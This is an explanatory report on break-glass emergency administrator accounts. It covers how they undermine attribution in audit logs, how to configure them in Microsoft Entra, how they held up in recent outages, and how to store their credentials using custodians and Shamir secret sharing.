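# Break-glass emergency accounts and accountability during outages

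## What break-glass accounts are and why they threaten accountability

A break-glass account is an administrator account that an organization reserves for emergencies in which normal administrator access does not work. The name comes from fire alarms labeled with the instruction to break the glass in an emergency, as Barrett, Joyner and colleagues explain in *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter of Google's 2020 handbook on secure and reliable systems. Microsoft prefers the term "emergency access account", and some administrators say "firecall account". The account usually isn't assigned to one person, so that whoever is available can use it. As a result, the record of an emergency often shows what the account was used to do but not who used it.

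Suppose a company's staff sign in to their work systems through an identity provider, a service that checks who they are. At two in the morning, a faulty change to one of its rules makes it reject everybody. The administrators who could undo the change sign in through the same service, so they are locked out too. Two of them drive to the office, open a safe and take out a sealed envelope containing the password for an account named emergency-admin-1, which is exempt from the faulty rule. They sign in and undo the change, and by three o'clock the staff can work again.

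Other faults produce the same lockout. Microsoft's *Plan and implement emergency access (breakglass) accounts* lists several, including a failed link to an outside identity provider and a broken approval process for administrator roles. A customer with no emergency account must then rely on Microsoft's support staff and endure a longer outage. Recovery can also require physical work, as in 2012, when Google's engineers needed a power drill to end a failure of an internal password manager (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020, *Building Secure and Reliable Systems*).

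Authentication verifies who is making a request, and authorization decides whether that person may do what they ask. Multi-factor authentication requires two or more kinds of proof, such as a password together with a security key or a fingerprint. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Identity and access management* (2026), part of the Australian government's security manual, defines a privileged account as one that can alter or circumvent security controls. Attackers value such accounts, so the directorate wants administrators to work with just-in-time access, which is granted on request for a limited period rather than held all the time. An audit log is a system's record of events, typically which account did what and when. Attribution is the further step of establishing which person performed a recorded action.

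At an AI developer, a break-glass account may give access to the storage that holds model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere. Engineers must be able to reach that storage during an outage, and the developer needs to know exactly who accessed it.

### Three arrangements that share the name

The shared reserve account in the opening case is the oldest sense of "break-glass" discussed here, or close to it. *Break-Glass* (2004), a white paper by the Joint NEMA/COCIR/JIRA Security and Privacy Committee, which represents associations of medical-equipment makers, proposed emergency access to scanners and hospital information systems for cases where normal authentication fails. The log for such an account shows the account's name, a time, perhaps the machine from which someone signed in, and some or all of the changes.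 The Australian Signals Directorate warns that administrative work under a break-glass account "will not be directly attributable to individuals, and event logs may not be generated".

In hospitals, the word has since come to also mean an emergency override, a button or request that lets a signed-in, named user bypass a permission check. The American Medical Association describes the process in *Are restrictions requiring "break-the-glass" EHR functionality to access employees' patient records necessary*. To open a restricted chart, a clinician enters additional authentication information and a specific reason, without using a shared credential, and security or compliance staff monitor each access. *Emergency access* (2024), a US certification guide for health-record software, likewise calls for an identified set of users who can gain access in an emergency, for example by raising their own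 privileges, and treats this as an event for the audit log. It counts ordinary care as an emergency when timely access to a record becomes critical.

The log of an override can be detailed. *Break-Glass on FHIR solution* (2015) describes the log entry under FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data. The entry includes a code for "Emergency Override Started", the time, who declared the emergency, where that person was, the policy that allowed the override, and a free-text explanation from the user. A matching entry should mark the end of the override, but some software has no clear session and so no clear moment to write it.

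A third use of the term covers fast-tracked just-in-time access. An engineer asks for extra powers on their own account, a colleague approves within minutes, and the powers lapse after a set time. Barrett and colleagues consider a second person's approval of broad access a useful breakglass mechanism for unusual work that no existing procedure covers. The log records who requested the access, who approved it and how long it lasted, and everything the engineer does appears under their own account. Google also attaches what Barrett and colleagues call a structured justification, such as a bug or ticket number, which a program can check against the data the engineer opened much more easily than it could check a free-text reason.

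Overrides and fast-tracked requests therefore leave much better records than a shared account does, because the person using them has already signed in. In the opening case nobody could sign in, so a request form that required it would have been useless. The shared account covers situations like this, when the better-documented methods may be unavailable.

Some organizations use "break glass" even more loosely than these three senses, for any administrator account in a live system, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The US government's catalogue of security controls, in the copy at STIGViewer, distinguishes between "emergency accounts" and "accounts of last resort". Emergency accounts may skip the normal authorization process when someone activates them. Accounts of last resort are rarely used, stay available and never expire automatically, so the sealed account in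 the safe is one of these. An auditor who hears that a company "has break-glass" therefore learns very little about what its logs contain.

### Why the account hides the person

*Reliability, security, and AI risk* illustrates the underlying conflict with an electronic door lock. A designer worried about accidents makes the lock open when the power fails so that people can get out, while one worried about intruders makes it stay shut. A break-glass account is meant to allow access during a failure, but most of the controls around it are designed to deny access, so its owner has to exempt it from one control after another to keep it usable.

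Break-glass accounts are exempt from several standard access controls. The Australian Signals Directorate wants systems to lock every account except break-glass accounts after at most five failed sign-in attempts. Its cloud blueprint, in *Enterprise users*, also exempts them from a rule that disables accounts after 45 days without use, since they may well go unused for longer than that. The account's password never expires, and its top administrator role is permanent so that no one has to request it through a system that may be down. Microsoft also advises customers not to tie the account to any employee's own phone or hardware token, because that employee may be unreachable in an emergency.

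Each of these choices makes sense for availability, but several also remove a way of tracing an action to a person. In daily work, the identity provider matches an account to one employee, that employee carries the second factor, and a request for just-in-time access records a name and often a reason. When all three are missing, an action can be traced only to an account name.

In *Privileged Access Management* (2025), a chapter of New Zealand's government security manual, the country's signals-intelligence agency (GCSB) tells agencies not to associate an emergency account with any individual user. The same chapter asks them to ensure that every user of privileged access can be uniquely identified, and to prevent or minimize shared credentials. Both instructions are right, but an agency can follow both only if it identifies the user by some means other than the account.

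Multi-factor authentication does not by itself restore accountability. Practical 365's *Lifeline or Liability*, an article for Microsoft administrators, reports that Microsoft no longer exempts emergency accounts from its multi-factor requirement. That makes a stolen password much less useful to an outsider. But the second factor for these accounts is typically a security key kept in a safe, so using it proves only that someone got into the safe, not who it was.

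Practical 365 argues for shared break-glass accounts on two grounds. Administrators use their own privileged accounts every day, which exposes those accounts to theft, and an account with no everyday purpose can have an alarm that goes off at any sign-in. The argument is sound against using everyday administrator accounts, but weaker against giving each administrator a personal reserve account that stays sealed until an emergency, since any sign-in to that account would be just as easy to detect. The stronger objections to personal reserve accounts are that the named person may be unreachable and that ten administrators would mean ten dormant accounts with full powers for someone to protect and test.

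### What a log entry can and cannot establish

In the opening case, the audit log might contain these three lines:

```
02:41:07   emergency-admin-1   signed in          workstation OPS-3
02:46:30   emergency-admin-1   changed a policy   "Administrator sign-in"
02:52:15   emergency-admin-1   signed out         workstation OPS-3
```

Suppose four people have access to the safe and OPS-3 is a shared machine in the operations room. Any of the four could have produced the entry "emergency-admin-1 changed a policy", and so could a fifth person who copied the password during last year's drill, if nobody changed it afterwards. Even if both administrators who drove in that night agree that they were at the desk, the log does not show which of them was typing at 02:46. Switching off a faulty rule as a repair and switching off a sound one as sabotage also both appear as a changed policy, unless the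 system stores the old and new settings.

Whether such a log provides accountability depends on the definition. Under one of several in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, accountability ensures that the actions of an entity "may be traced uniquely to that entity". The three lines meet this definition if the entity is the account. They don't meet another, under which accountability means tracing activities to individuals who may then be held responsible. Only the second definition helps an investigator decide whom to question, so in this report attribution always means attribution to a person.

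The payment-card industry has gone furthest in writing that demand into a rule. Requirement 8.2.2 of its security standard, PCI DSS, which WithPCI's *8.2.2 Group, shared, or generic IDs, or other shared authentication credentials* reproduces, explains that once several people share a credential, anyone in the group could have performed a given action. The rule nevertheless permits sharing in exceptional circumstances, and gives "break the glass" administrator access as an example. It attaches six conditions:

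- the organization prevents use of the account at all other times;
- use lasts only as long as the exceptional circumstance;
- someone documents the business reason;
- management explicitly approves;
- someone confirms the individual's identity before granting access;
- every action is attributable to an individual user.

The last two conditions rely on the procedure around the account, rather than the account itself, to identify the user. In *Does PCI DSS Requirement 8.2.2 allow users to share authentication credentials?*, the PCI Security Standards Council, which maintains the standard, suggests a password vault, software that releases a shared password only to a user whose identity it has confirmed. A vault entry that reads "released to J. Ortiz at 02:38" would greatly narrow down who might have taken the actions in the sample log. However, it would show only who received the password,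 not who used it. A vault that relies on the failed identity provider would also be inaccessible during the outage.

A company can know exactly who used emergency access and still be unable to reconstruct what that person did. Barrett and colleagues point out that emergency access often means an open-ended command session on a powerful system, and that an auditor can learn almost nothing about what happened in the session from a log entry for its start. A knowledgeable insider can easily get around many of the tools that record typed commands, and even a complete transcript may be hard to read. These problems affect named users as well as shared accounts.

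The Australian Signals Directorate now requires each AI agent to have its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish the agent's actions from those of the person it acts for. If an agent ran inside a break-glass session, investigators couldn't make that distinction, because its commands and the administrator's would appear under the same account name.

### Three tests for an emergency path

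An emergency path has to meet three requirements at once:

1. The path works when people need it.
2. No one can use it alone or unseen.
3. Someone can trace each action to a human afterwards.

For a break-glass account to work when needed, it must not rely on the service that has failed, its credential must be current, and the people who need the credential must be able to get to it.

To prevent one person from using an emergency account alone, an organization needs custodians, people it entrusts with a sealed credential or one share of it. Under a k-of-n threshold rule, no one can use the credential until any k of the n custodians act together. Dual authorization applies the same idea to individual commands, which the system runs only after two authorized people approve them. To prevent unseen use, the organization needs an independent log, a record kept where neither the outage nor the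 account's user can stop or alter it.

Tracing actions to a person depends on matching the system's log with evidence about people, such as who opened the safe and who sat at the machine. It also depends on rotation, which means replacing a credential so that the old one no longer works. Without rotation, everyone who has ever seen the password remains a suspect the next time the account appears in a log.

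A design can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. If only the night manager has the key to the safe, emergency access will probably work at two in the morning, but the night manager can also use it unobserved. Requiring three custodians in three cities makes it very hard for one person to use the account alone, but the custodians may not be able to assemble in time to prevent damage from the outage. If two administrators must each enter half of the password, neither can log in alone, though the log still shows one account name for whatever either of them does next.

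Finding out afterward which engineer copied a set of model weights does not bring the copy back, although tracing a deleted file to an engineer may help to restore it. A developer therefore has reason to limit how fast data can leave a protected environment (an egress limit) and to keep that limit in force even when someone uses a break-glass account.

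## Deciding which emergencies need an account, and setting it up

A break-glass account is useful for failures that an administrator could repair after signing in. Other failures lie in equipment that only a cloud provider can reach, and no customer's account will end them. An organization can tell the two apart in advance by working through five steps for each failure:

1. Describe the failure by what stops working, such as "the service that sends sign-in codes is down".
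2. Write down the repair and who has the power to make it.
3. List everything that person needs, from the phone call that wakes them to the last command they type.
4. Ask what each item needs in turn, and continue until the list reaches things that stand alone, such as a printed page or a metal key.
5. Cross out everything that the failure stops. If the repair needs anything crossed out, find a substitute and trace that too.

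Let N be the set of everything a repair needs, directly or indirectly, and F the set of everything the failure stops. The repair can go ahead only if N and F have nothing in common (N ∩ F is empty). If a company has several routes to the same repair, only one needs to meet this condition. In the case of the two administrators and the safe, the faulty rule was in both N and F for every ordinary account, but emergency-admin-1 was exempt from the rule, so the rule was not in N for that account.

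| Failure | Repair | What would defeat the account | Can the account help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside identity provider down | Sign in to the cloud service directly and give key staff another way in | The account also signs in through that provider | Yes |
| Second factor down | Let key staff use another method for a while | The account uses the same second factor | Yes |
| A policy locks out its own administrators | Correct the policy or switch it off | The policy covers the account too | Yes |
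| Network down | Repair the network or connect another way | The only route to the sign-in page crosses the dead network | Only with a separate route |
| Last administrator gone | Appoint a new one | The account disappears along with the departed person's | Yes |
| Cloud provider down | The provider's engineers fix it | No customer has access to the fault | Rarely |

Microsoft's identity provider, Entra ID, blocks deletion of the last account with the Global Administrator role, which has the widest powers. But many companies copy their accounts into Entra from a directory on their own premises, and Microsoft warns that a company can still lose its last administrator if someone deletes or disables the original account there.

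### How a repair comes to depend on itself

Settings that are sensible individually can combine to lock administrators out. In Entra, an administrator's role can be active, meaning its powers are always available, or eligible, meaning the holder must activate it for a limited period. Suppose a company makes all its top administrator roles eligible, requires approval for every activation, and forgets to name approvers. Entra then relies on anyone with an active Global Administrator or Privileged Role Administrator role to approve requests. Nobody has one, so nobody can approve the first activation, and Microsoft warns that this effectively locks administration of the whole organization. An emergency account with an active role prevents this, but one with an eligible role does not, because activating it would require the same approval.

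The tools and information people need to use the account can also depend on the system that has failed. Microsoft wants people to use emergency accounts only from a designated secure workstation. If staff unlock that workstation through the failed identity provider, they may be unable to reach the emergency sign-in page. The instructions may be on a document site that requires the same sign-in, and the custodians' phone numbers may be in a chat program that is down. After Microsoft starts enforcing multi-factor authentication on command-line changes, a customer can ask Microsoft support to lift the requirement temporarily, but Microsoft accepts that request only from a Global Administrator. A company may have trouble making the request if its Global Administrators are the people without a working second factor.

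Facebook ran into a much larger circular dependency on October 4, 2021. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, described the outage in *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021). During routine maintenance, a command meant to assess spare capacity cut all the connections in the network joining Facebook's data centers. A tool that should have stopped the command had a bug. The company's DNS servers, which translate names such as facebook.com into network addresses, lost contact with the data centers and stopped announcing themselves to the internet, as they were designed to do. Engineers then found that both their normal network access and their separate emergency network were down. The loss of DNS had also broken many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate.

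Facebook had to send people to the data centers, where strict physical security and tamper-resistant equipment slowed them down. A break-glass password would not have helped an engineer at home, who could not reach the machines. It might have worked for someone standing at a router, provided the router could check the password without contacting a server elsewhere. Janardhan thought the tradeoff worthwhile because the protections improve security every day and slow recovery only in rare events.

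### Testing the procedure on recent outages

The outage of February 23, 2026 is the clearest case for a break-glass account among Microsoft customers' recent outages. Some organizations use Entra to check the password and Duo, a Cisco product, for the second factor. That morning, a code change at Duo drove up processor use, and US users who needed both services had failures and timeouts, according to Duo's *All Deployments* (2026). The University of Northern Iowa initially blamed Microsoft in *Resolved* (2026). Microsoft later established, in an update reposted by another university, Missouri S&T (2026), that its own services had worked throughout.

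During that outage, a customer's administrator could have signed in with an emergency account whose security key was registered directly with Entra, as long as no policy sent the account to Duo. The administrator could then have let essential staff use a different second factor. Microsoft advises customers to write such contingency policies in advance and switch them on when needed. But loosening sign-in rules carries its own risk, and Microsoft posted its final update less than three hours after the incident began, so many organizations would reasonably have waited.

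The outages of October 2025 make a weaker case for emergency accounts. On October 9, Microsoft moved its management websites back onto Azure Front Door, the service that routes their web traffic, after an earlier incident. Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025) reports that the sites began to fail four minutes later. An administrator using an emergency account would have found the same pages broken. However, customers could still manage their systems through programming interfaces, according to the notice in Missouri S&T's *Azure services degraded* (2025). An administrator who knew the command-line tools could have kept working under their own account, without an emergency one.

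TechInformed reported that people also could not reach services that relied on Entra for authentication that week, and that Microsoft traced the disruption to misconfigured network equipment in North America. In an alert with a matching description, passed on by the software supplier Edsembli, Microsoft warned that users might not receive multi-factor messages. An emergency account with a hardware key doesn't need these messages, so it may have worked for customers whose only problem was not receiving them. Those customers would still have had to sign in to Entra, and they could not have used the account to repair Microsoft's network.

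Azure Front Door failed again on October 29, for more than eight hours. Magna5's *Microsoft 365 Outage* (2025) lists the Azure Portal and Entra's user management screens among the affected services. Microsoft's *MO1181369* adds the Exchange administration site and several security products. The fault was in the route to those pages, so a more powerful account would not have helped.

Smaller portal failures continued in 2026. IsDown's *Some users in the North America region may be unable to access* (2026) reports that administrators in North America had trouble reaching the Microsoft 365 admin center for about four hours on February 10, and that those who got in were sometimes unable to open a support ticket there. Pingoru's *Microsoft 365 (Admin Center) incident* (2026) records that Microsoft suggested a second web address for the same site during another incident on June 11. Because a break-glass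 account is meant for a different kind of failure, companies also need simple preparations for cases like these, including a printed list of alternative addresses, a support phone number, and practice with the command line.

The largest outage of the period began on November 12, 2026, and lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes (Redmond, 2026, *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*). In *Overreliance on digital ID platforms can disrupt supply chains* (Gibson, 2026), the research firm GlobalData presented it as a lesson about dependence on identity platforms. Its evidence includes the British supermarket Asda, whose online customers could not register or reset passwords. But these steps often rely on email, so they could fail while sign-in still worked. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a Windows defect in gateway servers for Exchange Online, the company's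 email service. Maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. The report lists more than a dozen affected services, but not Entra ID, Microsoft's identity platform.

An emergency account would therefore not have restored anyone's email. But the outage could have disrupted an emergency procedure for another fault if that procedure relied on email to reach custodians or on SharePoint for instructions. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft 365 Outage*, found that Microsoft's resellers reached customers by phone and text, and that one sent pop-up notices to customers' computers. Anyone writing a break-glass procedure should assume that email and chat will also be down.

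Customers also cannot fix some network failures. On September 30, 2026, a surge of updates overwhelmed a control service for Azure's network gateways, and some customers lost the private connection between their offices and Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) concludes that customers could have done nothing to avoid or reduce the impact. After failing for about 30 minutes to fetch their configuration, the affected gateways reconnected using the last working copy they had stored locally. An emergency account could not have repaired the control service, but an administrator with a separate internet connection might still have reached systems not behind the private link. The emergency procedure should therefore include a separate connection.

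A break-glass account can also matter if an intruder is active in the company's systems during a provider's outage. An administrator may need to disable an account immediately, and any sign-in that still works is valuable. This is a reason to have the break-glass account ready, but not to use it whenever a provider has trouble.

### Choosing the settings

Microsoft recommends at least two emergency accounts. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Break glass account setup*, part of the Australian government's cloud blueprint, also creates two, with the same roles and exemptions. The security company NVISO, in *Emergency Accounts*, considers one account sufficient if several hardware keys open it and the organization keeps them in different places. Extra keys are enough if the organization is only worried about a lost or broken key, but a second account also protects against someone deleting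 or misconfiguring the first.

A second emergency account helps much less against a fault that affects both accounts than against unrelated faults. If, for example, each account has an independent 10 percent chance of failing when needed, the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 percent. A further 5 percent chance that a single faulty policy blocks both accounts raises the chance of having no working account to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01, or about 6 percent, most of it from the shared fault. A third account with the same settings would barely change that figure, but giving the second account a different sign-in method might reduce it.

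The Australian blueprint and Microsoft both give emergency accounts the Global Administrator role. A narrower role would limit the harm from a stolen key, but nobody can predict exactly which setting will need repair. Organizations can sensibly narrow the scope by system instead, since one credential that opened everything would put all their systems at risk together. Microsoft notes that most organizations need separate emergency access for their own servers and for other companies' software, and it advises keeping cloud and on-premises access independent of each other.

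**Independence from single sign-on.** Many companies send their users from Microsoft's sign-in page to their own identity provider. Microsoft recommends that emergency accounts bypass that provider by existing only in Microsoft's cloud, under an address ending in onmicrosoft.com, with no link to the company's own directory. The account then still works if the company's provider fails, but not if Entra, Microsoft's identity service, fails.

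**Exclusion from access policies.** Entra's Conditional Access policies can require, for instance, that a user sign in from an approved device. Microsoft tells customers to put emergency accounts in a dedicated group and exclude that group from every policy that blocks or restricts sign-in. Its 2024 guidance asked them to exclude at least one account from all policies. Excluding the whole group makes recovery more likely, but it also lets anyone who can add members to the group exempt other accounts from the same policies.

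NVISO suggests adding back a restriction: a policy that accepts emergency sign-ins only from the known places where the keys are kept. This would stop a thief from using a stolen key elsewhere. It would also block an administrator who was using a mobile phone connection because the office connection had failed, since the sign-in would appear to come from the wrong place. A company that wants this protection should exempt at least one emergency account from the policy.

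In the Google handbook, Barrett and colleagues describe a breakglass mechanism that bypasses the authorization system completely. They would normally restrict it to the team responsible for keeping the service running. If a company's access system checks every request regardless of network location, they would let the bypass work only from "panic rooms", which have extra physical security. They acknowledge the irony of relying on location again. Panic rooms suit a company with staffed sites in several regions better than one with a single office that might lose power.

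Microsoft's multi-factor authentication requirement applies even to accounts that a company has excluded from its own policies. Microsoft began to require it on its main administration websites in October 2024, and for changes made through command-line tools a year later. Customers with technical difficulties could postpone the second phase until July 1, 2026. An emergency account protected only by a long password can now meet all of the company's own sign-in requirements and still be blocked by Microsoft.

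A company that plans to use the command line when the portals fail should test separately that its emergency key works there, using up-to-date tools. When someone tries to make a change without a second factor, some command-line programs prompt for one, but others only return an error.

**Keys or certificates.** Microsoft recommends a passkey on a FIDO2 security key, a small device that proves possession of a secret without revealing it. It also accepts a certificate, a digital credential issued by the organization's own certificate system. NVISO prefers the hardware key because certificates depend on that system, and because phones and laptops need charging and updates even inside a safe. *Don't Get Locked Out* (Tiffiany, 2026), a guide for nonprofits on Microsoft's community site, describes one such dependency in its certificate instructions. Entra needs a web address where it can check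 whether the organization has canceled a certificate. If that address is on the organization's own servers, an outage there could interfere with emergency sign-in. Certificates also have end dates, but Microsoft says emergency credentials must not expire.

For most organizations these are good reasons to start with hardware keys. NVISO advises registering several for each account, preferably from different makers in case one maker's product has a flaw. But Microsoft also wants emergency accounts to use a different sign-in method from the one everyday administrators use, and many administrators now carry hardware keys. A faulty passkey setting could then lock out both groups. A company that already runs a reliable certificate system can protect one emergency account with a key and the other with a certificate, so that no single setting disables both.

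**Names.** Tiffiany advises against obvious names such as "breakglass", while the Australian blueprint uses "Break Glass 1" and "Break Glass 2". An obscure name gives little protection against an intruder who can list everyone with the Global Administrator role, and it may lead a colleague to delete an account that seems unused. If the company chooses a coded name, it should record the account's purpose where administrators will see it.

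### Whether emergency powers should be permanent

Microsoft, the nonprofit guide and the Australian blueprint all recommend that the emergency account's administrator role be permanent. Bistolfi, Georgescu and Hodson (2025), in *The Data Enclave Advantage*, call the traditional arrangement fundamentally flawed. They propose break-glass accounts with no standing powers. Someone using such an account can only request temporary access, which several people must approve and the system automatically withdraws after a short time. Every activation alerts the security team.

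The proposal makes a stolen key less dangerous. A thief with the key to a permanently privileged account has full powers on signing in, but one who can only submit a request must still deceive the approvers. The powers are also withdrawn automatically, even if an administrator forgets to give them back.

The paper's evidence is weaker than its conclusion. It cites a breach of Microsoft and says the attacker used an account with this type of elevated access. But by its own description, the attacker entered through an old test account that had accumulated powers over time. The case shows the danger of forgetting a privileged account, which is different from sealing one and watching it for any sign-in. Two of the three authors work for AlienGiraffe AI, and the paper promotes a new architecture for data access.

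An outage of the service that grants the powers is harder to handle. In the earlier example, the two administrators could have signed in with such an account and requested the Global Administrator role, but the faulty rule would have kept the approvers from signing in to approve the request. During the Duo outage, approvers who used Duo could also have been unable to sign in. If the granting service has failed, the administrators cannot submit the request at all.

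Delays matter even when the service works. In Entra, a request lapses if approvers don't act within 24 hours, and customers cannot change that limit, according to *24 April* (2026), an automated digest of changes to Microsoft's documentation. Entra emails people about role activations, but in November 2026 an approver who waited for the email could have missed most of the 24 hours.

A company could run the granting service separately, with its own sign-in system, network connection and approvers. That would meet the objection for many outages. But someone must be able to repair the separate service when it fails, and that person needs access that does not depend on it. The service must also be able to grant top-level access, so it still holds a permanent privilege and is as valuable a target as the account it replaced.

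Temporary access should be the normal response to an emergency when the granting service and the approvers are available, because it limits the powers granted and records who asked for them. For other emergencies, the company needs at least one account whose powers are already active. Because no one approves each use of this account, the company can divide control of its credential between custodians so that a second person is still involved.

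### An application identity as a fallback

Even a well-configured emergency account can fail if someone creates a policy that blocks all users and forgets to exclude it. Some administrators therefore keep a further fallback, an application identity, which is an account for a program that Microsoft calls a service principal. It signs in with a certificate or a stored secret, and it is not subject to policies written for human users or to Microsoft's mandatory multi-factor authentication rule. If it has the Global Administrator role, an administrator could use it to undo a policy that had locked out everyone in the organization.

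Practitioners disagree about whether this is wise. *Service Principal as a 'Plan B' emergency access break-glass account*, a post by a Microsoft employee writing in a personal capacity, reports a poll on LinkedIn and X. Of 817 votes, 165 (20.2 percent) were for the idea, 327 (40.0 percent) were against and 325 (39.8 percent) were "maybe". The post combines the last two groups to describe nearly 80 percent as opposed or hesitant, but one could equally combine "yes" and "maybe" to describe 60 percent as open to the idea. The voters chose to take part, the same person could have voted on both sites, and the poll asked for opinions rather than experience of lockouts. These limits make the poll poor evidence of who is right, though it is still good evidence that experienced people disagree.

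In the comments, two practitioners described regaining access to locked organizations by using an application's permissions, so the method can work. Companies that manage hundreds of customers' systems also argued for it because they would struggle to store physical keys for each customer. Opponents replied that a single application with access to many customers would give an attacker a way into all of them.

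The most serious objection to this fallback is that other administrators can take control of the application. In Entra, anyone with the Application Administrator or Cloud Application Administrator role can create new credentials for applications. An intruder who captured one of those accounts could create a credential for the emergency application and become a Global Administrator without touching the certificate in the safe. A company that adopts this fallback must guard those lesser roles as closely as the Global Administrator role, or they will give intruders an easier way to gain the same access.

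The post's author leans toward using the method for free and developer accounts, whose owners may have no payment record to prove ownership to Microsoft support. For large customers with a dedicated Microsoft team, the author says "maybe". The suggested design keeps the certificate's private key in a hardware device so that nobody can copy it, and raises an urgent alert on any use.

An application identity helps when a policy blocks people but Entra still works, not when Entra itself is down. It would have added little during the portal failure of October 9, 2025, because administrators could already use programming interfaces through their ordinary accounts. It also makes attribution harder, since the log would name the program instead of the person who gave the commands. For an organization with two emergency accounts, checking both after each policy change would prevent most of the lockouts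 that this fallback is meant to repair, without adding another route to full control.

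## Storing the credential so that one person cannot take it alone

In the opening case, any of the four people with access to the safe could have taken the envelope alone. Requiring a second person would prevent that, but it could also delay an honest administrator who is working alone during an outage.

### Four storage methods

| Method | What it depends on | Speed | Trace of retrieval | Typical failure |
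|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed envelope in a safe | The building and someone who can open the safe | Minutes on site, otherwise travel time | A broken seal, and a safe log if people sign it | One person opens the envelope and replaces it |
| Hardware key in a safe, with the PIN elsewhere | The safe, a PIN holder and a working computer | Minutes on site, plus a phone call | A missing key, and the PIN holder's account of the call | Wrong PINs lock the key |
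| Password vault with dual release | The vault's servers, the network and the approvers' sign-in | Minutes from anywhere | Names and times for the requester and approvers | The outage stops the vault too |
| Secret split into shares | k custodians and a machine to combine their shares | An hour to several days | None, unless the custodians sign for their part | Too few custodians, or lost shares |

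A tamper-evident envelope shows damage if someone opens it. It needs no network or electricity, but it doesn't prevent theft, and the damage goes unnoticed until someone checks. In its 2024 guidance, Microsoft advises customers to check emergency accounts at least every 90 days, so a thief who opened the envelope the day after a check could have the password for almost three months before the next one. The thief could also put the paper in a new envelope, though a colleague who keeps a list of serial numbers could detect the swap. To prevent one person from taking the password alone, the envelope needs to be in a safe with two locks, with a different person holding the key to each.

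Storing a PIN-protected hardware key in a safe splits access between people who can open the safe and people who know the PIN. Under the FIDO2 standard, a key locks after at most eight wrong PINs in a row, so a thief has about eight chances in a million of guessing a random six-digit PIN. The same limit can lock out administrators who have the wrong PIN written down. Someone who learns the PIN in a drill and later gets access to the safe can use the key alone, so the company should change the PIN whenever the list of people with safe access changes.

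A password vault with dual release gives out the password only after two named people approve. It's quick and leaves the best record, but *Simplifying break glass account security with YubiKeys*, a page from the hardware-key maker Yubico, lists an outage of such a tool among the emergencies that call for a break-glass account. *Overview of break glass accounts*, a guide on a personal blog, mentions an offline copy in a sealed envelope as another way to store the password. A company that uses both must also put the envelope under two people's control, because a thief will go for whichever copy is easier to take.

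### Why half a password is a weak share

Microsoft's 2024 guidance describes a common practice of dividing the password into two or three parts, writing them on separate pieces of paper and storing those in separate fireproof safes. The guidance suggests using at least 16 random characters. A 16-character password made only of letters and digits has 62^16 possibilities, or about 4.8 × 10^28. Someone who has read the first half has only eight characters left to guess, with 62^8 possibilities, or about 218 trillion.

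Suppose someone who holds half of a password has also stolen the scrambled copy of it that a server uses to check sign-ins, and can test ten billion guesses a second. Trying every possibility for the other half would take about six hours, while trying every full password would take about 150 billion years. If the password is split into three parts, someone who holds two of them may have only five characters left to guess, which would take a tenth of a second.

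Guessing through the sign-in page is far slower, so the missing half of a long random password still gives real protection there. A company can also easily remove the guessing problem by making the password 32 characters long, so that someone with one half still has 16 characters to guess. But the company still needs both pieces of paper to sign in, and a fire at either location would destroy the password. LIMSWiki's *Secret sharing* contrasts schemes that give an attacker more information with each share with secure ones, which are "all or nothing". A good emergency scheme also has to work when some shares are missing.

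### How Shamir's secret sharing works

Physical locks can meet both requirements, but they are practical only for small groups. In a textbook puzzle, eleven scientists want a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. Each of the 462 possible groups of five must lack the key to a different lock, so the cabinet needs 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) replaces the locks with a short calculation.

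A small example uses arithmetic modulo 17, which keeps only the remainder after division by 17, so that 20 becomes 3. Let the secret be 5, and let any two custodians be able to recover it. The person dividing the secret picks a random number from 0 to 16, here 3, and uses the line f(x) = 5 + 3x. Custodian 1 gets f(1) = 8, custodian 2 gets f(2) = 11 and custodian 3 gets f(3) = 14. Two points determine a line, so any pair can find the slope and then the value at x = 0:

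```
Custodians 1 and 2:  slope = (11 - 8) / (2 - 1) = 3    secret =  8 - 3×1 = 5
Custodians 1 and 3:  slope = (14 - 8) / (3 - 1) = 3    secret =  8 - 3×1 = 5
Custodians 2 and 3:  slope = (14 - 11) / (3 - 2) = 3   secret = 11 - 3×2 = 5
```

Custodian 1 alone learns nothing about the secret from the number 8. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8. If the secret were 6, the slope would be 2, and if it were 16, the slope would be 9, because 16 + 9 = 25, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and every slope was equally likely. Ordinary arithmetic would leak information, because a custodian who knew that the slope was a positive whole number could conclude that the secret was less than 8.

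For a threshold of k, the line becomes a curve with k − 1 random coefficients:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹ (mod p)

Here s is the secret and p is a prime number larger than both s and the number of custodians. Any k points determine the curve, while k − 1 points leave every value of s equally likely. A real scheme uses a far larger p, because anyone could try all 17 possible secrets in the example.

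Adding a custodian doesn't change the others' shares. In the example, a fourth custodian would get f(4) = 17, which becomes 0, and a fifth would get 3. Shamir also describes giving important people several shares, so that a company's president can sign checks alone. For a break-glass account, that would let one person use the credential alone, which the scheme is meant to prevent.

Emergency accounts in Microsoft's cloud now need a second factor, so splitting only the password isn't enough. A company could instead split the PIN of a hardware key, or the password that unlocks a certificate's private key.

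### When the secret is whole again

Shamir's check-signing device accepts three executives' cards, builds a temporary copy of the company's key, signs the check and destroys the copy. Until then, the complete key exists on one machine, where malicious software or the person who maintains the machine could copy it. The same risk arises when someone first divides the secret. With a password, the exposure lasts longer because the person at the keyboard can remember it or write it down.

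Threshold signing avoids the problem by never rebuilding the key. Each custodian's device calculates with its own share, and only the results are combined. In the example, the secret is 2 × 8 − 11 = 5. Suppose a system needs 4 times the secret, which is 20, or 3 modulo 17. Custodian 1 computes 4 × 2 × 8 = 64, which reduces to 13, and custodian 2 computes −4 × 11 = −44, which reduces to 7. These add up to 20, which reduces to 3, and neither custodian has seen the other's share or the secret. An observer could work back from 13 to the share 8 in this simplified version, so real schemes disguise the partial results. The method works for credentials that sign something, such as certificates, but not for a password that someone has to type.

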